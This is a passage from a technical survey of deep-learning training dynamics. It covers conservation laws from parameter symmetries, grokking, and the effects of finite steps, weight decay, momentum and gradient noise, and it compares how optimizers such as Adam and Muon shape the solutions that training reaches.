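The same approach works for other groups. A group is a set of elements with a reversible rule for combining them, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones, take the place of the frequencies. For the reorderings of three, four and five objects, Morwani and colleagues proved that each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irreducible representation, and that the network uses all of these representations except the trivial one. A network of 2,000 neurons trained on the reorderings of five objects matched this result.

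Levine points to experiments by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which other networks learned only some of the representations, and the selection changed with the random seed. As of September 2026, his open problems included finding the probability of each selection given the group, the network's width and the strength of weight decay. These experiments are compatible with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem requires a minimum width, squared activations and a special norm, and it describes the global maximum of the margin, which training may not reach.

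Symmetry gives part of the answer for modular addition. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero k preserves all the sums but exchanges the frequencies. If the starting weights are independent and follow the same distribution, no frequency can be more likely than another. Symmetry does not determine how many frequencies a network learns or which ones occur together. The argument fails for the group of reorderings of five objects, because any relabelling that preserves the group's multiplication table leaves each irreducible representation unchanged.

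Another approach is to follow training from the beginning. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) does this for a network with squared activations that learns modular addition with p = 20. The inputs are shifted copies of a pattern made of three cosine waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss falls in steps, each corresponding to a new frequency in the network. In Morwani and colleagues' encoding, by contrast, all frequencies are equally strong, so only the starting weights can favour one over another.

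### Grokking as a change of solution

Modular addition is also the task on which researchers first observed grokking. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a transition from a lazy solution to one that depends on the margin. The paper considers a smooth homogeneous network trained with a small weight decay λ, which continually shrinks the weights. The starting weights have a large scale α but cancel, so the network initially outputs 0.

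Because the output grows as a power of the weights' size, a network with very large weights can fit the data by changing their direction only slightly. It therefore behaves like a linear model built on the features it had at the start. Meanwhile weight decay reduces the weights to about αe^(−λt). At around

t = (ln α)/λ

they are small enough that the network can no longer fit the data without turning substantially. It then leaves the lazy solution and moves towards a stationary point of the margin problem. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the network is still at the lazy solution at 99% of this time and has come close to a stationary point by 101% of it, which is why the change looks sudden.

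Whether the change improves test accuracy depends on the data. In the diagonal linear network from the previous section, the early solution has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm. If training reaches the global optimum, the late solution has the largest margin relative to the sum of absolute values, which favours sparse coefficients. Lyu and colleagues trained such a network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs, only three of which affected the label. It fitted the training data quickly, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%. They then constructed a task that suited the early solution. Test accuracy on this task started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

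The predicted timing is roughly right in their matrix completion experiment, where a model with α = 10 had to fill in a 97×97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The experiment used squared error, so the late solution has a small norm instead of a large margin. At their step size and weight decay, the formula puts the change at about 230,000 steps, and they observed it after roughly a million.

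For modular addition, the evidence is less direct. Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on 40% of the addition table for p = 97. The network fitted the training data within a million steps while test accuracy stayed near chance, and test accuracy then jumped to 100% within about ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump, as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually, so in this experiment weight decay accounts for the suddenness of grokking but is not necessary for learning the rule.

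Several other explanations of grokking remain possible. Earlier work attributed it to instabilities in the optimizer, random drift among solutions that fit the data, or the slow formation of useful features. Another proposal was that networks generalize well only within a narrow range of weight norms. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at every norm, so the norm alone cannot be the reason. Levine describes a research programme that treats grokking as a move between regions of weight space with different amounts of degeneracy. Lyu and colleagues say that large starting weights with small weight decay may be only one of several causes.

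There is also a gap between the two results on modular addition. Morwani and colleagues derive the cosine waves from the complete addition table, whereas grokking is visible only when part of the table is held out of training. Neither paper proves that the maximum-margin network for 40% of the table gives the right answers for the other 60%.

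## Correcting for step size, weight decay, momentum and noise

Real training takes finite steps, usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and often adds weight decay and momentum. All of these break the conservation laws, but one can often calculate by how much.

### Finite steps

In a network with the rescaling symmetry of uvx, one step of gradient descent replaces u by u − ηg_u and v by v − ηg_v, where g_u and g_v are the slopes of the loss. Squaring and subtracting gives

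new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) − 2η(ug_u − vg_v) + η²(g_u² − g_v²)

The middle term is zero because the gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction (u, −v). The balance therefore changes by exactly η²(g_u² − g_v²).

For the loss ½(uv − 1)² at u = 2 and v = 0.1, the slopes are −0.08 and −1.6, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (2.008, 0.26), and the balance u² − v² falls from 3.9900 to 3.9645. Because g_u is proportional to v and g_v to u, the smaller weight has the steeper slope, and finite steps reduce the imbalance in this network. Gradient descent fits the data at (2.047, 0.489), where the balance is about 3.951, while gradient flow would end at (2.056, 0.486). For a short run with small steps, the uncorrected law is a good approximation.

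Finite steps affect other conserved quantities differently. The column sums before a softmax do not change, because they are linear in the weights and leave no squared term. The squared norm of weights before a normalization layer grows by η²‖g‖² at every step. Yang and Ziyin note that each finite step is still perpendicular to the symmetry direction at the point where it begins. The norm grows because a straight step leaves a curved surface, just as a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it. A neuron's balance can drift either way, depending on whether its incoming or outgoing weights have the larger gradient. Marcotte and colleagues left a general theory of such approximate conservation to future work.

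### Weight decay

With weight decay of strength λ, the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L − λw. The loss gradient still cancels from the balance h = u² − v², which leaves

dh/dt = −2λh, so h(t) = h(0)e^(−2λt)

After n steps of size η, t equals ηn. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the starting balance halves about every 6,900 steps. A column sum decays at half this rate, as e^(−λt).

Weight decay also determines where training can come to rest. At a resting point, ∇L = −λw. The dot product of ∇L with (u, −v) is zero, so u² − v² must be zero too. Every resting point is therefore balanced, whatever the starting weights were.

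For weights before a normalization layer, the same argument would require a norm of zero, so there is no resting point. Instead, the norm tends to settle where the shrinkage from weight decay matches the growth from finite steps:

2λ‖w‖² = η‖g‖²

Kunin and colleagues show that the weights then keep turning at a constant √(2ηλ) radians per step, or 0.01 in the setting above.

The norm affects learning because a step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one, and a long vector also has a smaller gradient. Tanaka and Kunin show that the direction of the weights therefore changes at a speed proportional to 1/‖w‖². They tested how much this matters in VGG-11, an image classifier, by resetting the norm of every filter to its starting value after each step. At a learning rate of about 0.001, this made almost no difference. At about 0.03, the networks whose norms could change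 reached higher test accuracy. Enforcing the conservation law therefore changed the learned function, even though the norm itself does not affect the outputs.

### Momentum

With momentum, the optimizer moves along a running sum p of past gradients:

p ← βp + ∇L, w ← w − ηp

The number β is often 0.9. The weights now have inertia, and their path approximately follows the earlier equation with mass m = η(1 + β)/2 and friction μ = 1 − β. In that equation, friction reduces the speed C of the weights along a symmetry, but the term m · (dχ/dt) · (dθ/dt) can keep them moving.

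For the rescaling symmetry, this term is m times (du/dt)² − (dv/dt)², which is generally not zero, so the balance drifts. For a rotation of two hidden neurons in a linear network, the term is zero, so C decays as e^(−μt/m) and the product e^(μt/m)C stays constant. This conserved quantity depends on time and the velocities as well as the weights.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) prove in *Keep the Momentum* that conservation laws under momentum generally depend on time. Linear networks have fewer laws than under gradient flow, unless they are sufficiently over-parameterized, and ReLU networks have none. Under momentum, the rotation gains a law and the rescalings lose theirs. The new law is of little use for prediction because training normally starts with zero velocity, so C starts at zero and stays there whatever the starting weights are.

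Momentum also makes the effect of initialization fade faster. In Tanaka and Kunin's solution for normalized layers, momentum makes weight decay erase the starting norm 1/(1 − β) times as fast, or ten times as fast for β = 0.9. In their formula for the norm's growth from finite steps, momentum multiplies that growth by (1 + β)/(1 − β)³, or 1,900 for the same β, if the gradient is steady. If successive gradients were independent noise, the factor would be only 1/(1 − β)², or 100, the same as from raising the learning rate tenfold.

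### Tests on an image classifier

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin and colleagues tested these corrections on VGG-16, a network with about 18 million weights. They trained it for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. Each run used batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01, and one of four strengths of weight decay. They tracked the column sums of the last layer, the squared norms of filters before batch normalization, and the differences in squared norm between consecutive layers.

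The learning rate of 0.1 gives about 39,100 steps of that size. The decay formulas then leave the following shares of the starting values.

| Weight decay λ | Share of a column sum left | Share of a starting balance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 68% | 46% |
| 0.0005 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.04% |

For column sums, this share is the whole prediction. For norms and balances, one must add the contributions of all the finite steps, each discounted by the weight decay since then:

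h(t) = e^(−2λt)h(0) + η∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) (‖g_u‖² − ‖g_v‖²) dτ

In the researchers' plots, the measured curves lay almost exactly on the predicted ones, though the researchers give no numerical error. The column sums decayed smoothly. The filter norms only grew without weight decay but could rise and fall with it. The theory predicts that, with momentum, column sums behave like a weight on a spring and overshoot zero if friction is low enough. They did oscillate with β = 0.99.

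These tests are weaker evidence of predictive power than the plots suggest. Only the column sums were predicted from the starting weights. For the norms and balances, the researchers recorded the gradients during the same run and put them into the integral. The sum over discrete steps is an algebraic identity for gradient descent, so the close match confirms that the continuous formula approximates that sum well, but it does not show that anyone could have known the balance in advance. The method also covers few quantities. The researchers count 12,751 combinations of weights in the version with batch normalization, or about one for every 1,400 weights.

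### Gradient noise and the balance it prefers

A gradient computed from a batch differs from the gradient of the whole training set by random noise. Each example's gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, so the noise is too. To first order in the step size, random batches therefore do not affect the dynamics in the symmetry directions, but a summary by the Stanford AI Lab states this conclusion without the qualification. The exact change η²(g_u² − g_v²) contains squares, and the average square of a noisy gradient is the square of its mean plus its variance. The variance often remains after the mean has shrunk near the end of training.

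Suppose the labels for the network uvx at x = 1 are 1 plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5. Each step multiplies the balance by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on the current example. Even when uv is close to 1, r² averages at least 0.25. With η = 0.1 and one example per step, the balance halves within about 280 steps and continues to shrink long after the network has learned the right function. With the exact gradient, the balance would stop changing once uv reached 1.

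Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, generalize this to all symmetries whose direction is a symmetric matrix times the weights. These include rescalings and the scale symmetry of normalized layers. Let S be the batch size, and let T_u and T_v be the variances of the single-example gradients on the two sides, each summed over its weights. When noise dominates the finite-step effect, the balance h = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² obeys

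dh/dt = −2λh + (η/S)(T_u − T_v)

As u grows and v shrinks along the orbit, T_u falls and T_v rises, because the gradient for each side is proportional to the size of the other. When u is too large, T_v exceeds T_u and the noise pushes h down; when u is too small, the reverse happens. Except in degenerate cases where the noise vanishes, each orbit therefore has exactly one point where the effects cancel, which Ziyin and colleagues call the noise equilibrium. This point can lie at infinity, as it does for normalized weights without weight decay, whose norm grows forever.

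Equal noise does not always mean equal size. In a two-layer linear network whose inputs and label noise are the same in all directions, the equilibrium without weight decay satisfies

‖W₁‖²/(number of inputs) = ‖W₂‖²/(number of outputs)

With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the first layer's squared size is ten times the second's, whereas weight decay alone would make them equal.

In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments with matrix factorization, stochastic gradient descent reached the predicted weights, while full-batch training from the same initial weights ended more than an order of magnitude away. In deep linear networks trained on handwritten digits, the middle layers converged to the same norm even when their initial norms differed at random. The prediction also worked for the hidden representation of a two-layer tanh network, which has no exact rescaling symmetry. Full-batch training produced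 a quite different representation.

Ziyin and colleagues go further than the theorem when they conclude that stochastic gradient descent converges to solutions that are independent of the initialization. The theorem gives one equilibrium for each orbit but does not determine which orbit training reaches. Two runs could therefore learn different functions even if their starting balances had no effect on their final ones.

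The drift also stops if the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Ziyin and colleagues consider this irrelevant for large language models, which train on far more text than they can fit. The argument is less convincing for fine-tuning on a small dataset. Full-batch gradient descent with finite steps has a similar equilibrium, but Ziyin and colleagues found that models reach it much less easily.

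Noise can influence the learned function if it changes the balance early enough. The speed of the drift is proportional to η/S. When this ratio is large, the balance approaches its equilibrium while the network is still learning, and the equilibrium then shapes the features instead of the starting balance. When the ratio is small, the network fits the data before the balance has moved much.

### Collapse to simpler networks

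Discrete symmetries have no conserved quantities, but they create sets of weights that gradient training cannot leave. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. If all of a neuron's weights are zero and its activation satisfies σ(0) = 0, its gradients are zero and its weights stay at zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that noise can pull training into these sets even when the loss gradient points away from them.

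The mechanism is multiplicative noise, which shrinks along with the distance to the trap. A quantity that rises by 50% or falls by 40% with equal probability grows by 5% on average at each step, but one rise and one fall together multiply it by 0.9, so in the long run it almost certainly goes to zero. Chen and colleagues' simplest model is a weight θ with loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at 0. Near zero, the gradient makes θ grow at rate μ, while noise of strength ζθ lowers the growth rate of log θ by ζ²/2. When ζ² exceeds 2μ, the weight collapses to the local maximum at zero.

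In a network, this can decide what the model learns. Chen and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy examples of a low-rank target. The analysis assumes balanced layers, aligned starting weights and a particular structure of the noise. Under these conditions, the network never learns a component of the data whose singular value is below

ηζ²/2

With η = 0.1 and ζ = 2, this threshold is 0.2. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces it to 0.02, so components between the two values can now grow, but they start very close to zero and take time to move away from it. This takes longer after a longer first phase. The weakest components often reflect noise in the data, so suppressing them improves accuracy on new inputs.

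The researchers looked for the same effect in VGG-16 and in ResNet-18, another image classifier. They replaced ReLU with GELU, because ReLU's extra symmetry might create larger traps. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as predicted, but batch size had complicated effects that the simple theory does not explain.

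In a further experiment, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Training longer at this rate before lowering it to 0.01 still improved the final test accuracy, and the longer runs had fewer independent neurons. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

In the diagonal linear network, finite steps shrink the product uᵢvᵢ, which starts at α² and determines how sparse the solution is. Each step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is the slope for coefficient i. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that large steps and noisy gradients push these networks towards sparse solutions. Predicting from the original α would therefore give the wrong coefficients.

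### Using noise to choose a solution

If noise favours some solutions, one can try to arrange the model so that it favours the desired ones. Aladrah and colleagues do this with their formula for coefficients of 1 or −1, ½v(3u² − v² + 3), and they add noise to the training labels to keep the mechanism active. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient, one step gives

u ← (1 − 3ηvg)u

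v ← v − (3ηg/2)(u² − v² + 1)

The first update multiplies u by a random factor, so under suitable conditions u collapses to zero, as in the previous examples. When u = 0, and as long as the noise continues, the second update is zero only at v = 1 and v = −1, where the coefficient is exactly 1 or −1.

The test problem was to recover the 1,770 interactions between 60 magnetic spins from 1,062 energy measurements. Each interaction was either 1 or −1. Infinitely many sets of real-valued interactions fit so few measurements, and different sets give different energies for new arrangements of the spins. Ordinary training without a penalty ended with a total error of 893, or about 0.5 per interaction. The new parametrization recovered all the interactions almost to machine precision in ten runs with different training noise.

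Here the noise selects a function, not just a point on an orbit. But the researchers knew the answers were 1 or −1, and they chose the learning rate and noise level by comparing an initial run with the true interactions. Their method also treats each coefficient separately, so extending it to weights that interact, as in a neural network, would require new constructions.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

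Gradient descent with step size η can settle in a valley of the loss only if the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, is below 2/η. Above this limit, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the previous one. Large networks often train with sharpness close to 2/η, a condition known as the edge of stability.

In the network uvx, the sharpness at a solution is u² + v² = √(h² + 4), so the most balanced solutions are the flattest. Suppose training starts at (3, 0.34) with η = 0.25. The sharpness is about 9.1, above the stability limit of 2/η = 8, so the error changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.02 to about 0.86 over the first 17 steps. Each step multiplies the balance h by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, so the growing oscillation reduces h. Once the sharpness is low enough, the oscillation dies out. The balance falls from 8.88 to about 6.4, and the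 final sharpness is about 6.7. Gradient flow would have kept the balance at 8.88 and converged to a solution that is unstable for gradient descent at this step size.

Large steps thus set an upper limit on the imbalance in this network. In deeper networks the effect is less certain, because training can also reduce sharpness by changing the function. Noise doesn't always lead to flat solutions. Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise equilibrium of a linear network can be flatter or sharper than the starting point, depending on the data and initialization.

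They also use this drift to explain warmup, the practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. In a small matrix factorization problem, training diverged when it began with a learning rate of 0.008. It stayed stable when the first 5,000 steps used a lower rate, starting at 0.001, because by then the noise had moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley.

### Judging whether the start still matters

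These results suggest a rough calculation for stochastic gradient descent (optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, need their own analysis). The first number to compute is the share of the starting balance that survives weight decay over n steps:

e^(−2ηλn/(1−β))

If this is close to zero, the final balance is almost useless for inferring the starting one. For example, the VGG-16 run with λ = 0.0001 keeps 46% of its starting balance without momentum, but adding β = 0.9 at the same learning rate would leave 0.04%.

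If the share is close to one, finite steps and noise may still have replaced the starting value. In uvx with label noise of variance s², they leave roughly

e^(−η²s²n/(S(1−β)²))

once the network fits the data. Without momentum, noise erases the balance faster than weight decay when ηs² is greater than 2λS. Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves the effect of noise per step. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the forgetting per training example unchanged, for noise as well as for weight decay.

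In a real network, where s² is not a single known number, one can estimate the total drift by averaging ‖g_u‖² − ‖g_v‖² for a neuron over a few hundred batches and multiplying by n(η/(1−β))². The estimate is rough because the gradients change during training and a steady gradient under momentum causes more drift than noise does. If the drift is much smaller than the starting balance and weight decay has removed little, the conservation law is still a reasonable guide. If the drift is larger, the equilibrium is a better starting point for a prediction.

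How quickly weight decay shrinks the balance must also be compared with how quickly the network learns. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the balance of VGG-16 halves in about 18 passes through the data. If the network forms its main features in the first few passes, the starting balance can shape them and then disappear from the weights. A final balance near zero therefore does not prove that the starting balance had no effect on the learned function. Continued training may later undo this effect, as in the explanation of grokking in which weight decay eventually ends the lazy phase.

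## Allowing for the optimizer

Developers of large language models rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam has long been their default, though some, including the developers of DeepSeek-V4, have recently moved to Muon (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*). Both optimizers transform the gradient before each step, so results derived for gradient flow may no longer hold.

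Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient g and v of its squared gradient g². The update is

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. At the first step, m equals g and √v equals |g| (after a standard correction for averages that start at zero). Every weight therefore moves by almost exactly η, whether its gradient is large or small.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradients into a matrix M, factors this as M = AΣBᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and steps along ABᵀ, so every nonzero singular value of the step is 1.

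Without averaging, both optimizers change u and v in the network uvx by the same amount at each step, and in the same direction as long as both weights are positive. With small steps they therefore conserve u − v, whereas gradient flow conserves u² − v². Starting from (2, 1), they end near (1.618, 0.618), while gradient flow ends at (1.817, 0.550).

### Rotating the weights

Rotating both factors of a matrix product UVᵀ by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which replaces (U, V) with (UQ, VQ), leaves the product unchanged. An optimizer is equivariant under this symmetry if starting from the rotated weights produces a rotated copy of the original path. The two runs then have the same product UVᵀ as each other at each step.

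Gradient descent is equivariant under rotations but not under symmetries that stretch some weights and shrink others. This is why starting points on the same orbit of the diagonal network could lead to different functions.

Suppose u and v have two weights each, the output is w = u·v, and the loss is ½w². One run starts with u = v = (1, 0), and the other starts with both vectors rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.707, 0.707), so both have an initial output of 1. With η = 0.1, one step gives the following outputs.

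| Optimizer | Output from (1, 0) | Output from (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Muon | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Adam | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Adam's runs differ because squaring each entry of the gradient does not commute with a rotation. The gradient for u is (1, 0) in the first run. Squaring its entries and then rotating gives (0.707, 0.707), while rotating first gives (0.5, 0.5). From the rotated start, Adam moves each of the two weights by 0.1, so its step is about 1.41 times as long as in the first run.

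Muon's update does commute with rotations. If M has the singular value decomposition AΣBᵀ, Muon's step is ABᵀ. Replacing M with MQ gives the decomposition AΣ(QᵀB)ᵀ, so the step becomes ABᵀQ, which is the old step rotated by Q. In practice, Muon approximates ABᵀ by applying a polynomial in M and MMᵀ a few times. This approximation is also equivariant, because (MQ)(MQ)ᵀ = MMᵀ.

Singh turns this into a general criterion. An update that depends only on the current gradient G is equivariant exactly when it has the form

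H(GGᵀ)G

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. Applying the same nonlinear function to every entry of G never qualifies. There is a shortcut for optimizers that take the steepest step of a given size, where a norm defines the size. If rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm, the optimizer is equivariant. Muon's norm, the largest singular value, passes this test. The norm usually associated with Adam, the largest absolute entry, does not.

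### Nine optimizers on one task

Singh used the criterion to sort nine optimizers into two groups and tested whether the groups reach different solutions. The task was to recover a 40×40 matrix of rank three from 462 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of all 1,600 entries. A matrix of this size and rank has only 231 free parameters. But the model was a product of two 40×40 factors and could represent any rank, so infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements exactly. Singh started the factors close to zero, where gradient flow favours low rank, and used no weight decay.

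Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam are equivariant. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Scalar-Adam is Adam with a single v, averaged over all the weights, so every weight has the same step size. The other five optimizers are coordinate-wise, meaning they rescale individual entries. Signum and Lion use only the signs of averaged gradients, while Adam, RMSProp and Adafactor divide by estimates of gradient size.

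Each optimizer ran with three random seeds until it fitted the data, for up to 20,000 steps. The error in the table is the distance from the true matrix divided by that matrix's size. The effective rank measures how many singular values contribute substantially.

| Optimizer | Equivariant | Mean error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
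| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Every run with an equivariant optimizer had a lower error than every run with a coordinate-wise one. The worst equivariant run had an error of 0.313, and the best coordinate-wise run had an error of 0.337. If the nine optimizers were ranked at random, the four equivariant ones would take the first four places with probability 1/126, although several of the nine are too similar to count as independent tests.

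The result depends somewhat on the learning rates. Singh chose the rate with the lowest error for each optimizer, using the same three seeds. With each optimizer's fastest-fitting rate instead, eight optimizers still fell into the predicted group, but Muon's error rose to 0.91. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five rates from 0.0003 to 0.03.

### From Adam to a shared step size

Adam and scalar-Adam differ only in the denominator of the update, so Singh could interpolate between them. Let s be the square root of the average of v over all the weights. Ignoring ε, the mixed denominator is

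(√v)ᵖ · s¹⁻ᵖ

which gives Adam at p = 1 and scalar-Adam at p = 0. As p fell from 1 to 0, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and finally 0.201. Retuning the learning rate does not explain the improvement, because at a fixed rate of 0.001 the error also fell from 0.576 to 0.201. At the highest rate tested, 0.1, there was no improvement.

The low error at p = 0 has a theoretical explanation. Varying a step size shared by all the weights changes how fast they move along the path of gradient flow, but not the path itself, so training keeps the low-rank bias and still conserves the balance UᵀU − VᵀV. Singh proves this for continuous training and checks scalar-Adam numerically. In the nine-optimizer experiment, the size of the balance started near zero and ended at 0.14 under scalar-Adam but at 5.37 under Adam. It reached 1.65 under Muon, which recovered the matrix almost perfectly,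 so an optimizer can find the low-rank solution without conserving the balance.

Moving from Adam to scalar-Adam restores equivariance and removes the differences in step size between weights. To separate the two effects, Singh tried a version in which each row of a factor has its own v. This version is equivariant, but step sizes still differ between rows. Its error was 0.461, which closes about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes this 30% to the symmetry and the rest to unequal step sizes. The two effects are not fully separated, because averaging over a row also evens out the step sizes within it.

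Another experiment suggests that the choice of basis has little effect on Adam's average error. Adam is equivariant under reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, but not under general rotations. On twelve versions of the task, Singh started Adam from weights transformed in each of these ways. Both kinds of transformation moved the starting weights equally far, but only the general rotations changed the learned matrix, by about a third of its size. The average error was almost the same, 0.537 with the rotations and 0.544 without them. Adam's basis affects which matrix it learns, but no basis is better on average when the starting weights are random in all directions.

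Adam and gradient descent reach different solutions even when the steps are very small. Singh also had the optimizers fill in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. At a learning rate of one millionth and equal training loss, scalar-Adam's matrices differed from those of gradient descent by at most 0.06%, while Adam's differed by 5% to 18%. When each used its best learning rate, neither Adam nor gradient descent was consistently more accurate on the missing entries. The low-rank bias helps when the true matrix has exactly low rank, but real data may not have this property.

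### Rotated copies of a transformer

Singh also tested the optimizers on a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 47. One copy started from ordinary weights. A second started from the same weights, except that Singh rotated each head's query and key matrices together at random, which leaves the model's function unchanged. Both saw the same data in the same order. For comparison, a third copy started from the original weights with random changes of about one ten-millionth.

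After one step of Adam, the rotated copies' outputs on held-out additions differed by 0.4%, more than 10,000 times the difference between the outputs of the original and the slightly perturbed copy. By the end of training, the rotated copies' outputs differed by 77% and their query-key products by 56%. Under gradient descent with momentum and under scalar-Adam, the rotated copies remained almost identical.

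Under Muon, the rotated copies drifted far apart late in training. The slightly perturbed copy drifted just as far from the original, so the cause was sensitivity to rounding errors, not a failure of equivariance.

Two models that start as the same function can therefore become different functions under Adam, even with identical data. The difference was not visible in accuracy on held-out additions, which differed by at most 0.23 percentage points within each of six pairs of rotated copies trained with Adam. However, all the models got only about 40% of these additions right.

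The same happens in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When Adam fine-tuned on a text task from rotated starting points, the learned updates differed by 28% but gave almost the same held-out loss. The attention experiment does not transfer directly to models with rotary encoding, because that encoding removes most of these rotations.

### Three exceptions

Signum is not equivariant, yet it can recover the matrix. With a learning rate that fell from 0.003 to zero over 20,000 steps, its error was 0.445. Extending the schedule to 40,000 steps reduced the error to 0.054, and extending it to 60,000 reduced it to almost zero. On larger matrices, from 64×64 to 256×256, 40,000 steps were enough for all ten seeds. A lower starting rate of 0.001 failed on the 40×40 task, with errors of at least 0.65 at every schedule length.

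Singh considered whether signum's averaged gradient becomes a rank-one matrix, which would keep the update simple. The measurements ruled this out, because the largest component of the signed update accounted for only 10% to 24% of its squared size. Signum's success remains unexplained. The clear division between the two groups holds only for the shorter training budget.

Shampoo, by contrast, did worse than predicted. It is equivariant for any positive damping, a constant added to the matrices that multiply the gradient. With the damping fixed at 1, it had a higher average error than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. For 256×256 matrices, the errors were 0.918 for Shampoo and 0.741 for Adam. Singh did not tune the damping, so a better value might reverse the order, but equivariance alone evidently did not ensure a good result. The seven optimizers other than Shampoo and signum fell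 into the predicted groups at every size.

Singh constructed the third exception deliberately. This optimizer multiplies the gradient of U by (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹ and the gradient of V by (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹. It is equivariant, but its best error on the 40×40 task across the tested values of the damping λ and learning rate was 0.609, compared with Adam's 0.573.

### What equivariance leaves undecided

Equivariance guarantees that two starts that differ by a rotation lead to the same product, but it doesn't determine what that product is, because the matrix H in the formula H(GGᵀ)G is still free. In the simplest cases, H changes only the singular values of the gradient, not its directions, so one function h(σ) describes the whole optimizer. Gradient descent has h(σ) = ησ, and Muon without momentum has h(σ) = η. Both are equivariant, but they treat weak components of the data very differently.

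In the earlier factorization example with singular values 4 and 1, gradient flow learned the larger component first. Under Muon's rule, the square roots of both components grow at the same constant speed. Both components reach 1 at the same time. The smaller one stops there, and the larger one takes equally long to grow from 1 to 4. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as a loss of simplicity bias, since the model no longer passes through simpler solutions on its way to the full one.

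This seems to conflict with Muon's near-perfect recovery of a rank-three matrix. To investigate, Singh added a tail of weaker components to the target. Muon was more accurate than gradient descent while the tail held less than about 4% of the target's energy (the sum of its squared entries), and less accurate beyond that. Growing all components equally is therefore not a handicap when the target has only a few. Muon also needed a large learning rate to succeed on the original task, where its error was 0.000 at a rate of 0.03 but 0.748 at 0.01. No theorem yet derives the rank of the learned solution from h, and Singh names such a theorem as the natural next step.

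Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences on tasks with several possible solutions. In one, a linear network had to translate seven input formats into seven output formats after training on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared representation that also worked for the other 35, and the network's middle layer had a rank of about four. A simplified Muon, with exact singular values and no momentum, fitted the 14 combinations equally well but failed on the rest.

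The full version of Muon failed in a similar way on a small transformer. The model learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it did this almost as well as it counted in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it did poorly.

In a third experiment, neither gradient descent nor Muon was consistently better. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also revealed the answer. The researchers then removed the pixel to test how well the network had learned the digits themselves. Gradient descent learned the stronger feature first. When the pixel was faint, that feature was the digit, and gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the shortcut first, and Muon did better. Whether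 simplicity bias helps therefore depends on which feature is stronger in the data.

These are small tasks designed to have a hidden structure. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show how Muon behaves at scale, where plain stochastic gradient descent is too unstable to be an alternative.

### Margins under Adam and Muon

For classifiers, the optimizer determines which margin training tends to increase. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove corresponding results for Adam, where the margin is relative to the largest single weight, and for Muon, where it is relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix. As with gradient descent, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the margin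 problem in deep networks.

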